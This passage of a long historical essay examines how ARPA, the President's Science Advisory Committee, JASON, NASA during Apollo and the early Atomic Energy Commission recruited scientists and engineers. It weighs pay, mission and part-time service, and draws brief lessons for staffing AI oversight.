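When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, the United States was at peace, and its government had been struggling to recruit its share of the best scientists. The satellite had an enormous psychological and political effect, though Van Atta doubts that it was a very significant technical achievement. Within about two years the government had three new ways to use scientists who did not want a government career. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) borrowed them from industry for a year or two. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) met for two days a month. JASON, a group of mostly physicists, spent part of each summer on military problems.

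### What Roy Johnson gave up

Neil McElroy became Secretary of Defense five days after the Sputnik launch. The Army, Navy and Air Force were competing to control space and missile-defense research, and he wanted one agency to run that research for all three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally refused to endorse the plan, and an Air Force general told senators it would be a very great mistake. President Eisenhower backed McElroy, who created ARPA by directive on February 7, 1958. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA.

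McElroy chose Roy Johnson, a vice president of General Electric, as ARPA's first director. Johnson left a job that paid $158,000 a year for one that paid $18,000, and unlike the dollar-a-year men, he gave up his company salary. No scientist on the Manhattan Project can have taken a pay cut close to $140,000.

The figure probably overstates what Johnson gave up. He was rich, so the money mattered less to him than it would have to most people, and he planned to stay only 18 months to two years. Some people also thought he would not last much longer at General Electric, because a price-fixing scandal had damaged the company's president, his patron. Nobody implicated Johnson, who said he left because his superiors had not faced up to the problem. On either account, he might have earned less than his old salary if he had turned the job down.

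He also got a great deal of power, which the decision rule counts under A, the job's other attractions. McElroy let him believe he would run the space program, and one associate recalled that in the early months they had money, status and everything else a government could give. He soon lost much of that power as the administration moved most of ARPA's space work to NASA and the armed services. Johnson left in the fall of 1959, somewhat disillusioned.

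### Scientists on loan from industry

ARPA had no technical staff when Johnson arrived. The civil service employed few people of the kind he needed, and its salaries put outsiders off. The Defense Department had already faced this problem with a group that evaluated weapons, which did badly with civil service staff. In 1956 officials helped set up the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a private nonprofit that could pay more, to supply that group with scientists. In March 1958 IDA agreed to supply scientists to ARPA as well.

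Johnson wrote to large companies to ask whether IDA could approach particular employees. IDA then hired most of them for about a year, under contracts it arranged with their employers. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, led the group. IDA paid his salary, and he served as ARPA's chief scientist without government pay. By May 1 eight people were at work and nine more had agreed to come by mid-June. The Deputy Secretary of Defense personally approved every IDA salary above $25,000, which suggests that some of these advisers earned far more than the director they advised.

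The speed of this recruiting shows how widespread the alarm over Sputnik was. It is weak evidence that mission made up for low pay, because IDA had removed most of the pay gap and the recruits expected to return to industry.

These borrowed experts did much more than advise. They sat in ARPA's Pentagon offices, chaired meetings with other agencies and had the most say in choosing contractors. Charles Townes, a physicist who joined IDA in 1959, recalled that they officially made no decisions, but "the Pentagon literally had no staff". ARPA mostly funded proposals it had not formally requested, and IDA's people would go to a single company and suggest that it submit one. L. P. Gise, who ran ARPA's administration, said he had been "waiting for the roof to fall in on us". He remembered quite a few cases in which someone tried to arrange something that would benefit him after he left, though he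 called these the exception.

Johnson responded in February 1959 by setting up a Program Council, made up almost entirely of government officials, to review each proposal. At its first meeting it approved six of fifteen items, sent seven back for more work and put off two. During 1960 ARPA hired more technical staff of its own and began to limit IDA to studies and analysis. Many of IDA's people opposed the change, though one of them later conceded that government staff were better at carrying out a program once somebody had put it together.

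The search for Johnson's successor showed how much the agency had depended on outside salaries. In November 1959 Charles Critchfield, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and now directed research at the aircraft maker Convair, agreed to become director. Convair paid him more than twice the director's salary, and he wanted to keep that pay, take $15 a day in expenses from the government and stay out of any decision that involved Convair. A 1951 law allowed the Secretary of Defense to hire up to ten people on such terms. But Congressman Chet Holifield attacked the arrangement as a conflict of interest, and Critchfield withdrew on November 15.

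McElroy's department then looked for someone Congress would not object to and settled on an Army general, Austin Betts. Donald Nelson had told the Truman Committee in 1942 that he could not get the men he wanted at government salaries, and Critchfield's withdrawal supports that claim. Johnson did accept a government salary, but few candidates were as rich as he was.

### How a program manager works

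DARPA is now best known for its program managers, who direct research done by companies and universities. A manager proposes a technical goal, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, and chooses who will do the work. The manager then gives more money to the approaches that succeed and drops those that fail. After a few years the manager leaves, often for a university or a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes a flat organization that gives managers with limited terms the trust and autonomy to take risks.

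Someone serving a short term has little reason to continue a failing project to protect a career at the agency. But as Gise noticed in 1958, a manager who will soon need a job may be generous to a possible employer.

Some of this model dates from ARPA's first years. McElroy decided on a small headquarters before he hired Johnson, and promised that ARPA would mainly use the armed services' laboratories and contracting offices. The agency had about 70 professionals by June 1959 and rarely more than 100 later. Only about 50 of them managed projects, so each was responsible for perhaps $4 million to $5 million of research a year. But the services' contracting officers did their own work first, so ARPA's orders were about six months behind when Betts arrived.

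The 1958 directive set no limit on anyone's term, and the early staff served short tours because of IDA's contracts with their employers. Betts created a separate office for each major program in 1960, and his successor, Jack Ruina, gave the office heads wide authority. Turnover was fast by custom, and ARPA had seven directors between 1958 and 1974.

DARPA received special hiring authority four decades after it was founded. According to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), the authority began with the defense act for fiscal year 1999, and Congress replaced that provision in December 2016. The original provision limited appointments to four years, with a possible two-year extension. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science*, still allows DARPA's director to use special personnel rules to recruit eminent experts.

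Nextgov's *Meeting of the minds* (2000) gives early results:

| | Before the special authority | Under it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to hire | 3.5 to 10 months for someone new to government | 34 days on average from offer to first day |
| Pay of the people hired | $110,340 to $240,000 in total compensation in industry | $109,000 to $150,000 in salary |

Some recruits gave up almost no pay, while others may have lost a good deal, though comparing their DARPA salary with their previous total compensation exaggerates the loss. Several had been vice presidents or chief scientists, and one had been a chief executive. For them, the mission may have made up for the remaining pay gap, but so may the chance to direct millions of dollars of research for a few years. Congress evidently did not want DARPA to rely on either alone, since it raised the pay and cut months of waiting from hiring.

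### Two days a month at the White House

The President's science committee was older than Sputnik. Truman had set it up as a low-profile group in the office that handled mobilization for the Korean War, after scientists and Pentagon officials opposed having a presidential science adviser. According to a paper in the Ford Library, Eisenhower moved the languishing group out of that office within a month of Sputnik's launch. It became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). He also appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his full-time science adviser.

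*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the committee worked. Its eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month, so a full term took about 96 days of meetings. The members supervised panels on special topics, which drew in several hundred more scientists. They were supported by a full-time staff, including about a dozen scientists, which became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962. The committee's main purpose was to give the President and his budget office independent advice to help them check the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies.

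Several of the advisers had already done war work. George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian in 1959, had run the explosives division at Los Alamos. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, had directed the MIT Radiation Laboratory. PSAC let its members return to government work without giving up their jobs.

Scientists working for Killian changed American policy on detecting nuclear tests. In 1958 experts meeting in Geneva saw few difficulties and designed a fairly simple system to monitor a test ban. Data from American tests that summer and fall revealed serious weaknesses in the system. One panel studied underground explosions, and another, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, studied explosions at high altitude. Both concluded that the government needed an intensive research program.

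In April 1959 Killian met the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and they gave the job to the Defense Department. ARPA took it over in September under the name VELA. The program helped equip a worldwide network of standardized earthquake-recording stations and later developed satellites to detect tests. The panels identified what the government did not know, but full-time officials had to spend the money and build the equipment.

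The President's interest gave his advisers unusual influence. Kistiakowsky told the officials responsible for VELA that Eisenhower considered it a high priority, and claimed authority to look into any delays. York, by then the Pentagon's head of research, recalled that he and Kistiakowsky kept the moratorium on nuclear tests going in 1959 and 1960 by rebutting claims that testing had to resume, though he admitted he might be exaggerating. If he was roughly right, the advice worked because an adviser in the White House had an ally with authority inside the Defense Department.

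The committee's position also depended on the President. Some members had publicly opposed projects the Nixon administration supported, including a supersonic airliner, and this probably contributed to the committee's end. Nixon abolished PSAC and the Office of Science and Technology in early 1973. The National Science Foundation took over the office's civilian functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017).

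### JASON's summers

JASON grew out of a worry that the Pentagon was still taking its advice from the generation that had built the atomic bomb. In 1958 the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and others held a conference to introduce younger physicists to military problems. A second conference recommended a permanent group. York approved it, IDA housed it and ARPA supervised it. Times Higher Education's *Fairweather fixers of US war machine* says JASON formally started on January 1, 1960, and that Townes did the most to create it, while York thought Wheeler mattered most.

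*JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes how the group worked half a century later. Its 30 to 40 members, mostly eminent academics, all held top-secret clearances. They met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. The questions had to be specific and answerable, and the answers had to rest on equations and scientific first principles. Members did not advise on policy. Between half and three-quarters of the studies were classified.

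JASON's members choose new members themselves, which is unusual for government advisers. Around 2001 DARPA, which supplied nearly half the group's budget, told JASON to admit three particular people. The members refused because the three did not meet their standards, and DARPA withdrew its funding. The group survived because a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract.

In the early years ARPA paid JASON members $200 a day, while Johnson had earned about $72 per working day as ARPA's director. York thought the members were patriotic but also "wanted to make a lot of money at it", and non-scientists at ARPA called them "the golden fleece". In Finkbeiner's kinder account, the name came from a founding member's wife, who thought of them as golden heroes.

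Short service changes the calculation in the decision rule because members give up only part of a year. Suppose that a professor in 1960 values a full year at her university at $16,000. A full-time government job pays $14,000, and moving would cost her $1,000 a year, so the mission and the job's other attractions must be worth at least $3,000 to her. If she joins JASON instead, she keeps her post and gives up 30 working days in the summer, which she values at $4,000. At $200 a day, she receives $6,000 in fees, so she is $2,000 better off even if she places no value on the mission. All these numbers except the $200 fee are invented.

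By 2004 the fee was $850 a day, and Finkbeiner reports that members could earn ten times as much consulting for industry. A member who could have consulted for 30 days at that rate gave up almost $230,000 a summer. Few professors can have been offered that much work, and many would have spent the time on their own research, but the fee no longer explains why people came. Members told Finkbeiner that they admired one another and enjoyed working together on subjects new to all of them, which they compared to being in graduate school again. They also cared intensely about the country's security. Their enjoyment belongs in A and their concern for the country in M, and her account does not separate the two.

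The group struggled to get even six weeks from its members, who had laboratories to run and families to see. Some came for only four days a week or skipped a summer. The group's leaders considered attendance their biggest problem, because much of the value came from long arguments in person.

### Vietnam and the contract disputes

In 1966 JASON members worked on an "electronic barrier" that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted in order to stop North Vietnamese infiltration into the South. The military built it only in pieces. The project divided the members, and when their part in it became public, those who taught at universities faced protests on campus.

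Scientists could now lose the respect of colleagues and students by working for a cause that had attracted them in 1960. In the decision rule, M fell for those who opposed the war, and A fell even for those who supported it. Yet 21 of the 1960 members were still taking part in 1970, and they made up more than half the group. Many probably stayed out of loyalty to one another. But JASON would have had trouble replacing them with people as good, because the sense of crisis after Sputnik had faded. In *The Jasons*, a review of Finkbeiner's book on the group, Panofsky (2006) wrote that physicists who advise on national security still face a conflict of values as they try to preserve their independence.

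JASON left IDA for the Stanford Research Institute in about 1973, and MITRE, another nonprofit center, later took over its management. The Pentagon had asked for bids on a new contract and was due to name the winner in mid-March 2019, but it canceled the competition on March 28, two days before the old contract expired. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) did not know why, and the office responsible refused to discuss it. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the Pentagon might still ask JASON for advice.

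Members of Congress from both parties objected in a letter of May 3. By then the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile had stepped in to support JASON for a year, according to *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019). In December FAS (2019) reported that Congress had directed the Pentagon to restore the arrangement. According to FAS, the Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in the fiscal 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million for its overhead.

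The group has since survived on MITRE contracts. The contract-tracking website HigherGov lists one from 2021 worth up to $47 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON after that contract expired on August 27, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The notice put the membership at about 70. In March the Pentagon placed an order that pays MITRE up to $7 million to support the group through February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026).

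### Do part-time advisers make up for their lack of authority?

The people who served on these terms had very different powers:

| | ARPA's borrowed staff, 1958–1960 | PSAC | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time asked | One or two years, full-time | Two days a month for four years | About six weeks each summer |
| Pay | IDA salary above civil service rates | Members kept their regular jobs | Daily fee of $200 at first, $850 by 2004 |
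| Authority | In practice, a leading say over projects and contractors | Advice to the President and his budget office | Technical answers to agencies' questions |
| Independence | Most expected to return to industry | The President could abolish it | Members choose one another, but agencies can stop paying |

There is some evidence that part-time service attracts better people. In 1960 ARPA could not get the eminent scientists it wanted to head its offices for missile defense and nuclear test detection. That same year it was supervising JASON, a part-time group whose early members included several physicists who won Nobel Prizes. York said the group was "not at all as worthwhile as the people in it thought", but he judged its scientific work "definitely a cut above" that of any other group with real access to defense problems.

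The comparison is imperfect because the jobs differed in more than their hours. An office head had to manage contracts and budgets, which many physicists would dislike even part-time. JASON also offered a high daily fee and the company of friends. Under Ruina, from 1961, ARPA attracted excellent people to its full-time posts after he gave those posts more authority. Part-time work is probably the easiest way to get a leading scientist's attention, but some may come full-time if the job carries enough authority.

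The main objection to relying on advisers is that they cannot inspect or enforce. JASON answers the questions agencies choose to ask, using the information agencies choose to provide. An agency that does not want to hear that its program is failing can ask somebody else. JASON did not formally track what happened to its studies, so its influence is hard to measure. Members thought they had saved the government billions of dollars by steering it away from technologies that would not have worked, but they had an interest in believing so.

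Some cases are clearer. The Pentagon canceled an Army program to build an electric gun after JASON found that nobody could make it small enough to fit on a tank. In 1995 JASON concluded that the government could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them, and the Clinton administration then signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. In both cases senior officials had asked JASON the question and were willing to act on the answer.

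Regulators often face people who do not want to be examined. They must demand a company's records, return the next week to check whether it has fixed a fault, and defend a penalty in court, and nobody can do that work in two days a month. A part-time expert may also have divided loyalties, as the dollar-a-year men did. In AI oversight, part-time experts could still design the tests or review the results if full-time officials collected the evidence and made the decisions.

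Congress has sometimes given JASON's advice more force by forbidding agencies to renew funding for a nuclear stockpile program until the group has reviewed it. JASON's members still cannot give orders, but officials who want the money have a strong reason to give the reviewers the information they need.

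## How did NASA staff the Apollo program, and what happened when it ended?

Engineers kept leaving government during the space race. NASA and its predecessor NACA lost more than 250 experienced people in the five years to early 1960, many of them to better-paid jobs in industry. Levine quotes a writer who complained in 1961 that the government was indirectly paying these people what it would not pay them directly. An engineer who moved to an aircraft company could keep working for the government under a contract that covered his higher salary.

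A few better-paid posts had not solved the problem. In 1949 Congress gave NACA ten Public Law 313 positions to recruit outsiders, but NACA's leaders decided to fill them from within. They reasoned that anyone they could attract would probably be less able than their own research chiefs, many of whom might resign if a weaker newcomer earned more. By 1956 they were asking for 60 such positions, mainly to keep existing staff, and Congress authorized 30.

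### What Congress let NASA pay

The Space Act of 1958 created a larger group of 260 excepted positions, which NASA's administrator could fill and pay outside the civil service rules. Salaries could reach $19,000 a year, or $21,000 for ten of the positions. On the day NASA opened, the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, ruled that the 260 included the Public Law 313 positions NASA had inherited. Congress had just raised the limit on those to 90, so the Space Act added about 170 new positions.

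| Date | Limit on excepted positions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 260 | Creation of NASA |
| June 1960 | 290 | Transfer of Wernher von Braun's rocket group from the Army |
| October 1961 | 425 | The Moon landing program |
| July 1963 | 425 | The Bureau of the Budget refuses NASA's request for 750 |

Just before Congress reformed federal pay in 1962, most excepted employees could earn up to $19,000, only $500 more than the highest civil service grade, GS-18. The positions were probably more valuable for the freedom they gave the administrator, who could create a senior post, choose someone for it and later change the job without going back to Congress. NASA's first two administrators, Keith Glennan and James Webb, used them to shape the organization. But the heads of NASA's research centers and program offices soon came to regard the positions they held as theirs to keep, which left Webb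 fewer to reassign.

Pay reform followed two official surveys in 1961. The Civil Service Commission's results showed such a large gap between public and private salaries that the White House appointed consultants to check the comparison. The Salary Reform Act of 1962 raised GS-18 pay to $20,000. It also raised the government-wide quota for the three highest grades to 2,400 and allowed agencies, with the Commission's approval, to fill a new category of scientific and research posts outside the quota.

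Webb asked for 750 excepted positions that October. The Bureau of the Budget refused and told him to apply for the new nonquota posts instead. He got much of what he wanted that way, and by the middle of 1966 NASA had just over 700 people in the top grades. But Levine concludes that the act did not make federal salaries above grade GS-15 truly comparable with private ones.

The goal of a Moon landing probably influenced Congress more clearly than it influenced any individual recruit. Congress raised the limit to 425 because President Kennedy had committed the country to the landing. In the decision rule, a popular mission can raise both P, the public job's pay, and M, the value a recruit places on the mission. This advantage did not last. In August 1966 the chairman of the Civil Service Commission told Webb that he found it hard to justify more senior posts for an agency whose program was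 not changing much. Two months later the Commission told agencies that new senior posts had to serve the "Great Society", President Johnson's domestic program.

### Where NASA found its people

NASA got its first employees by absorbing existing groups. It took in more than 8,000 people from NACA, according to *Birth of NASA*, and the Navy group that ran the Vanguard satellite project. In July 1960 it acquired von Braun's group, including its German engineers. Many of these people kept doing similar work for a new employer, so their presence at NASA is weak evidence that the space program attracted them.

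After that, NASA had to compete for staff. Excepted positions were seldom more than 2 percent of its workforce, so most recruits were still hired under civil service rules. In 1962, the Commission authorized a special examination for NASA alone. NASA administered it, graded it and decided much of its content. Applicants for research management had to show that they understood how research organizations work, which left the examiners a lot of room for judgment. According to an assessment that Levine quotes, the examination and the excepted positions together gave NASA almost complete control over whom it hired.

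The number of scientists and engineers on NASA's own staff rose from about 3,500 in mid-1960 to 14,500 in mid-1967. These are the places from which newly hired ones came:

| Previous place | 1961–62 | 1963–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| Federal government | 40.1% | 28.9% |
| College or university | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Other | 3.7% | 7.0% |

Right after Kennedy set the goal, the largest group of NASA recruits came from other federal agencies. They were already on government salaries, so most probably faced little or no pay gap, and a modest interest in space could have been enough to persuade them to switch.

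Industry became the largest source of recruits two years later. Higher federal pay may have helped, since the Salary Reform Act took effect during those two years. The Moon program had also become better known, and NASA may already have hired the people in other agencies who most wanted to come. Comparing recruits' old and new salaries would help separate these explanations, but the percentages do not include that comparison.

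NASA also borrowed managers from the armed forces. Officers came for three years, with an option for a fourth, and NASA reimbursed the services for their pay. The number of these officers rose from 77 at the end of 1960 to 323 at the end of 1966. They had experience running missile programs, which few civilians had when NASA began, and they did not count against NASA's staff limit. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, managed the Apollo program from 1964 to 1969.

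The officers were assigned to NASA, so their service is weak evidence of whether they would have taken a pay cut to work there. Many resigned their commissions at the end of the tour and took jobs in industry. Managing part of the space program probably improved their job prospects outside the military.

### Contractors did most of the engineering

Most of the scientists and engineers who worked on NASA's programs never joined NASA. They worked for companies and, in much smaller numbers, universities. Levine gives these approximate figures for the middle of each year:

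| Year | On NASA's staff | Employed by contractors | Contractors' share | Contractor staff per NASA scientist or engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3,500 | 7,300 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 1962 | 8,200 | 25,000 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 1964 | 12,400 | 68,800 | 85% | 5.5 |
| 1966 | 14,300 | 77,400 | 84% | 5.4 |
| 1968 | 13,715 | 51,350 | 79% | 3.7 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from Levine's counts. His text gives slightly different ratios, 1.5 for 1960 and 5.5 for 1966. By either set, each NASA engineer had far more outside work to supervise by the mid-1960s.

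NASA's leaders deliberately relied on contractors. In his foreword to Rosholt's *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (1966), Webb described an effort to have contractors do nine-tenths of the agency's work. He and his two closest colleagues personally questioned the boards that evaluated bids for competitively negotiated contracts of $5 million or more. Webb also complained that the history gave too little recognition to how hard it was to recruit senior executives and fit them into the agency.

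NASA awarded one large contract because it had trouble recruiting. It first planned to do most of Apollo's systems engineering at its headquarters. Systems engineering meant working out what the whole mission required and making sure that the rocket, the spacecraft and the ground equipment could meet those requirements together. Robert Seamans, who managed NASA's daily operations, recalled that the agency had difficulty finding people of the caliber it wanted and getting enough posts approved. NASA therefore asked the telephone company AT&T to set up a separate organization, Bellcomm, which started work in March 1962 and cost about $91 million over ten years.

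This happened less than a year after Kennedy proposed the landing, when the mission should have been at its most attractive. Seamans's recollection is good evidence that a famous mission did not by itself bring in enough senior specialists. But the shortage of posts would have limited NASA's hiring even with plenty of willing candidates.

After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA turned to another contractor, Boeing, for help checking the vehicle. Boeing already built the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon. Webb told Congress that Boeing would certify that all the parts of the vehicle worked together and that it was ready to fly. NASA insisted that Boeing's new role was only to advise, and said it had no time to build up its own staff for the job.

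### What the center directors thought was missing

At the end of 1968, George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programs, asked the directors of his three centers whether they could do without contractors for engineering support. Robert Gilruth, director of the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, replied that he had asked several times for a larger staff of his own. He accepted that government employees could never have done all the work, but he thought there should have been more of them. He gave specific examples of what his center lacked:

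- It had been "very weak" in systems engineering, analysis and the calculation of trajectories.
- It had developed practically no engineering competence in reliability and quality assurance.
- It had probably depended too much on three companies, Philco, IBM and TRW, to operate mission control.

The second weakness matters most for oversight, because an agency uses reliability and quality assurance to find out whether a contractor's product will work. Gilruth was writing around the time of the first crewed flight to the Moon, so he had little reason to make excuses for a failure, but like the head of any center, he had a reason to want a bigger staff.

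Levine gives a more favorable account of the contractors. Boeing's engineers searched the spacecraft for unintended electrical paths, a job NASA had known it should do but had lacked the people to carry out. Levine also finds that NASA did enough engineering itself to judge its contractors' work and, if necessary, take it over. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Gilruth and von Braun both wanted their managers to keep up their technical skills. It quotes Henry Pohl, an Apollo engineer, who said NASA's leaders knew what a contractor's job would take because they had grown up in laboratories "doing things themselves".

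Pohl and Gilruth could both be right. NASA's engineers were probably good at judging work they had once done themselves, but less good at judging work the agency had always bought. An office that paid outside firms for all its tests of AI systems could have the same difficulty judging whether a test was any good.

The staff limits also drove NASA to hire contractors for routine work such as data processing and maintenance. Support contractors grew from about 3,500 people in mid-1962 to nearly 34,000 in November 1967, almost as many as NASA's own employees. Congress's auditors estimated in 1967 that civil servants could have done the work under three contracts at the Marshall center in Huntsville for 19 percent less, and contract work at the Goddard center in Maryland for 7.4 percent less.

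That October the Civil Service Commission's lawyer ruled that NASA was using contractor staff illegally, because they were doing the agency's regular work. NASA agreed to turn 810 contractor positions at Goddard into government jobs. But it kept using support contracts, and in 1978 the courts upheld its right to do so.

### Why Apollo's engineers joined

*NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (Fries, 1992) uses interviews to follow engineers from childhood into their careers. NASA published the book, but some of the engineers in it criticize the agency freely. One chapter covers twelve men and one woman born between 1932 and 1949. Half of them started at NASA within a year of graduating from college. Because they were choosing a first job, their alternative to NASA was a starting salary elsewhere rather than an established career.

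George Sieger, as Fries calls him, is the best example of someone whom space drew away from industry. He had written a school paper about flying to the Moon, and he was in Formosa with the Air Force when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. After seeing its effect on people there, he was sure he wanted to work on space. He went to the aircraft company McDonnell, then answered a NASA advertisement in 1960 and later worked in mission control. But he had wanted to be a test pilot at McDonnell and had to settle for engineering, so he may have given up less by leaving than it seems.

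NASA attracted some engineers partly because it was civilian. Matthew O'Day, who worked on propulsion, had decided to use his skills only for peaceful purposes. Richard Lockwood, who simulated airflow around aircraft, liked having something other than war to push technology forward. Much aerospace work at the time was military, so NASA could offer them a purpose that many other employers could not.

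Status also helped NASA recruit. Hank Martin, who joined Goddard straight from college in 1966, recalled, "You were somebody on the block if you worked for NASA." Under the decision rule, status belongs to A, the job's other attractions, but NASA had this status because it was going to the Moon. An engineer who had no interest in space could still have wanted the prestige.

Many of the other reasons for joining NASA were practical. NASA and its predecessor ran programs in which students alternated between college and paid work at a research center. Ronald Siemans chose a college whose work program with NASA would help pay his expenses, and he expected it to lead to a permanent job. NASA later paid for many employees' graduate degrees as well. William McIver earned his master's and doctorate while working at the Lewis center in Cleveland, provided he made up the lost hours on weekends. Marylyn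 Goode took a job at the Langley center in Virginia because her husband had found a teaching post nearby. Hank Smith already lived in Florida when the government began building the Kennedy Space Center there. Fred Hauser was about to lose his student draft deferment in 1968 when he called the Marshall center and found an opening.

Richard Ashton, a physicist at Langley, turned down offers from Westinghouse and IBM that would have raised his salary by 50 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that he earned $10,000 a year and that moving would have cost him $500 for each year in the new job. He would have made $4,500 a year more by leaving, so he must have valued what Langley offered besides pay at least that much more than what the companies offered besides pay. He had dreamed of working for NASA since Sputnik, but he was waiting for a transfer to a research division, which he eventually got.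 Most of the $4,500 therefore probably reflects the work he wanted to do rather than NASA's mission. NASA had also paid his full salary and tuition while he earned a master's degree.

These interviews cannot show how common each motive was. Thirteen people are a tiny sample of a staff of thousands, and all of them had accepted a job at NASA. The sample leaves out engineers who chose Boeing over NASA and most of those who joined NASA but soon left.

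### The cuts began before the landing

At the beginning of 1966, about 420,000 people worked directly or indirectly for NASA. By 1969, the year Apollo 11 landed, the number had fallen to 218,000. Contractors had finished much of the development work by then, and Congress and the Bureau of the Budget were cutting NASA's funds as the Vietnam War and domestic programs competed for money.

Contractors' employees bore almost all of the reduction:

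| Year | Everyone working on NASA programs | NASA's permanent civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 307,000 | 34,126 |
| 1968 | 268,000 | 32,471 |
| 1969 | 218,000 | 31,733 |

Over these two years the total fell by 29 percent but NASA's own permanent staff fell by only 7 percent, so a government engineer's job was much safer than a contractor's. The difference was partly deliberate, since NASA had argued that contractors, rather than the civil service, should absorb swings in employment.

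The Marshall center, where von Braun's group had developed the Saturn rockets, lost 15 percent of its permanent staff between July 1967 and June 1969. Managers had planned to cut 700 people after Congress reduced NASA's budget in the fall of 1967, but a federal employees' union challenged the layoffs in court and obtained an injunction. By the time a court lifted it in April 1968, the managers' careful plan was no longer workable.

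Civil service layoff rules made it hard for managers to keep the people they most wanted. An employee whose job was cut could have the right to "bump" someone with a weaker claim to stay, who might then bump a third person. One change usually set off three or four others. Marshall's officials used a computer model of these rights to try to make the required cuts while losing the employees they considered least qualified.

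A section chief who lost the post might therefore end up as an ordinary engineer beside people he used to supervise, while a lower-ranked recent graduate left NASA. Von Braun thought the worst effect was the breakup of teams that had taken years to form. The staff's average age also rose. A committee Webb had set up recommended ranking the professional staff so that NASA could keep the top 25 percent in any future layoff.

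NASA often could not replace the people who left. In the year to June 1969, it filled about two of every five vacancies. The rate was much lower at some centers. Langley replaced one of every five people who left, and Marshall one of every fourteen.

### Where people went

Some young scientists and engineers at Marshall may have gone to the nearby Army arsenal, which had openings. People who left later faced a much worse job market. Time's *Aerospace* reported in 1971 that the industry employed just over one million Americans, more than 25 percent fewer than three years before. Boeing sent layoff notices to 7,000 people in a single week. It offered some of its Apollo staff in Florida jobs in Seattle if they paid their own way, but many could not sell their houses. Some engineers ended up working at gas stations.

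Other industries were often reluctant to hire former aerospace employees. Ware (1973) investigated whether employers' reasons were sound in *An Analysis of the Validity of Commercial Industry Employment Barriers*. He suspected that hiring managers relied on mistaken ideas about how these employees would behave. NASA paid for a study of how they might move into small companies, *Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises* (Green, 1972).

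Government employees had trouble too. NASA's Electronics Research Center, in the Boston area, had 802 permanent employees in June 1969. That August, NASA planned to have 900 there by June 30, 1970, but the center closed that day, and the Department of Transportation took over its buildings. According to NASA's account of the closing, the agency could place no more than a tenth of the center's employees elsewhere in NASA because of its shrinking budget and staff limits.

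Siemans, who had counted on a permanent job, finished college in 1971 and found that NASA was laying people off. "If you don't get it in writing, you'd better not believe the government," he said later. He went to graduate school in Houston and joined NASA the following year.

### Did the Moon make up for lower pay?

NASA clearly paid senior staff less than industry did, but for graduates the difference depended on the person. One mechanical engineer joined the Kennedy Space Center in 1966 for about $5,200 a year, the lowest of his offers. General Motors had offered him more than $8,000, but in Flint, Michigan, and he had known and liked the part of Florida around the space center since childhood. A mathematics graduate who joined Goddard in 1963 did not have to accept lower pay. She recalled that IBM was offering women a third less than men, while the government paid them equally.

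Engineers also had other options for most of the 1960s. Even at their peak, NASA's programs needed only about 5 percent of the nation's scientists and engineers by Levine's figures, although critics accused the agency of draining talent from the rest of the country. The most important alternative was a job with one of NASA's contractors. An engineer at North American Aviation, which built the Apollo command module, worked on the same mission for a company salary.

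The Moon landing can help explain why people went into space work, but not why some chose the government over a contractor, since contractors' employees worked on it too. About 84 percent of the scientists and engineers worked for contractors in 1966. That share largely reflects where NASA spent its money, so it does not show how many would have refused a government job. Those who joined NASA must either have had no comparable offer from a contractor or have wanted something besides the mission that a contractor did not offer, such as research, graduate tuition, a particular town or greater security.

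The third test, whether people stayed once the urgency ended, is hard to apply because so many lost their jobs. The best evidence comes from Marshall in 1968, when the landing was still more than a year away. After the court allowed the layoffs, turnover among research and development staff was three times as high as a year earlier. It rose even among people whose jobs were not at risk, and losses were especially heavy among the young. The chance to see the program through did not keep them in jobs they no longer thought secure. However, their part of the mission was nearly complete, so they may have felt they had little to lose by leaving.

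Staying at NASA after 1969 is even weaker evidence of devotion to space, because by 1971 few other aerospace jobs were available. NASA hired 925 college students in fiscal year 1966 and fewer than 200 four years later, but this drop does not show that graduates had lost interest, because staff limits and hiring freezes had closed most of the openings.

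## Could the early Atomic Energy Commission recruit scientists to oversee rather than build?

The Atomic Energy Commission could persuade leading physicists to advise it for a few days at a time, but it struggled to fill its senior full-time posts. In 1955 its full-time staff for judging reactor safety consisted of one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries.

The Atomic Energy Commission's early years resemble AI oversight more closely than any other episode of the period. From January 1947 the Commission, a civilian agency, had to direct a dangerous technology whose experts mostly worked for its contractors. From 1954 it also had to regulate private companies that wanted to use the technology. NASA's engineers judged contractors' work too, but NASA was buying what the contractors built, whereas the Commission had to decide whether a power company could build its own reactor.

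### The campaign for civilian control

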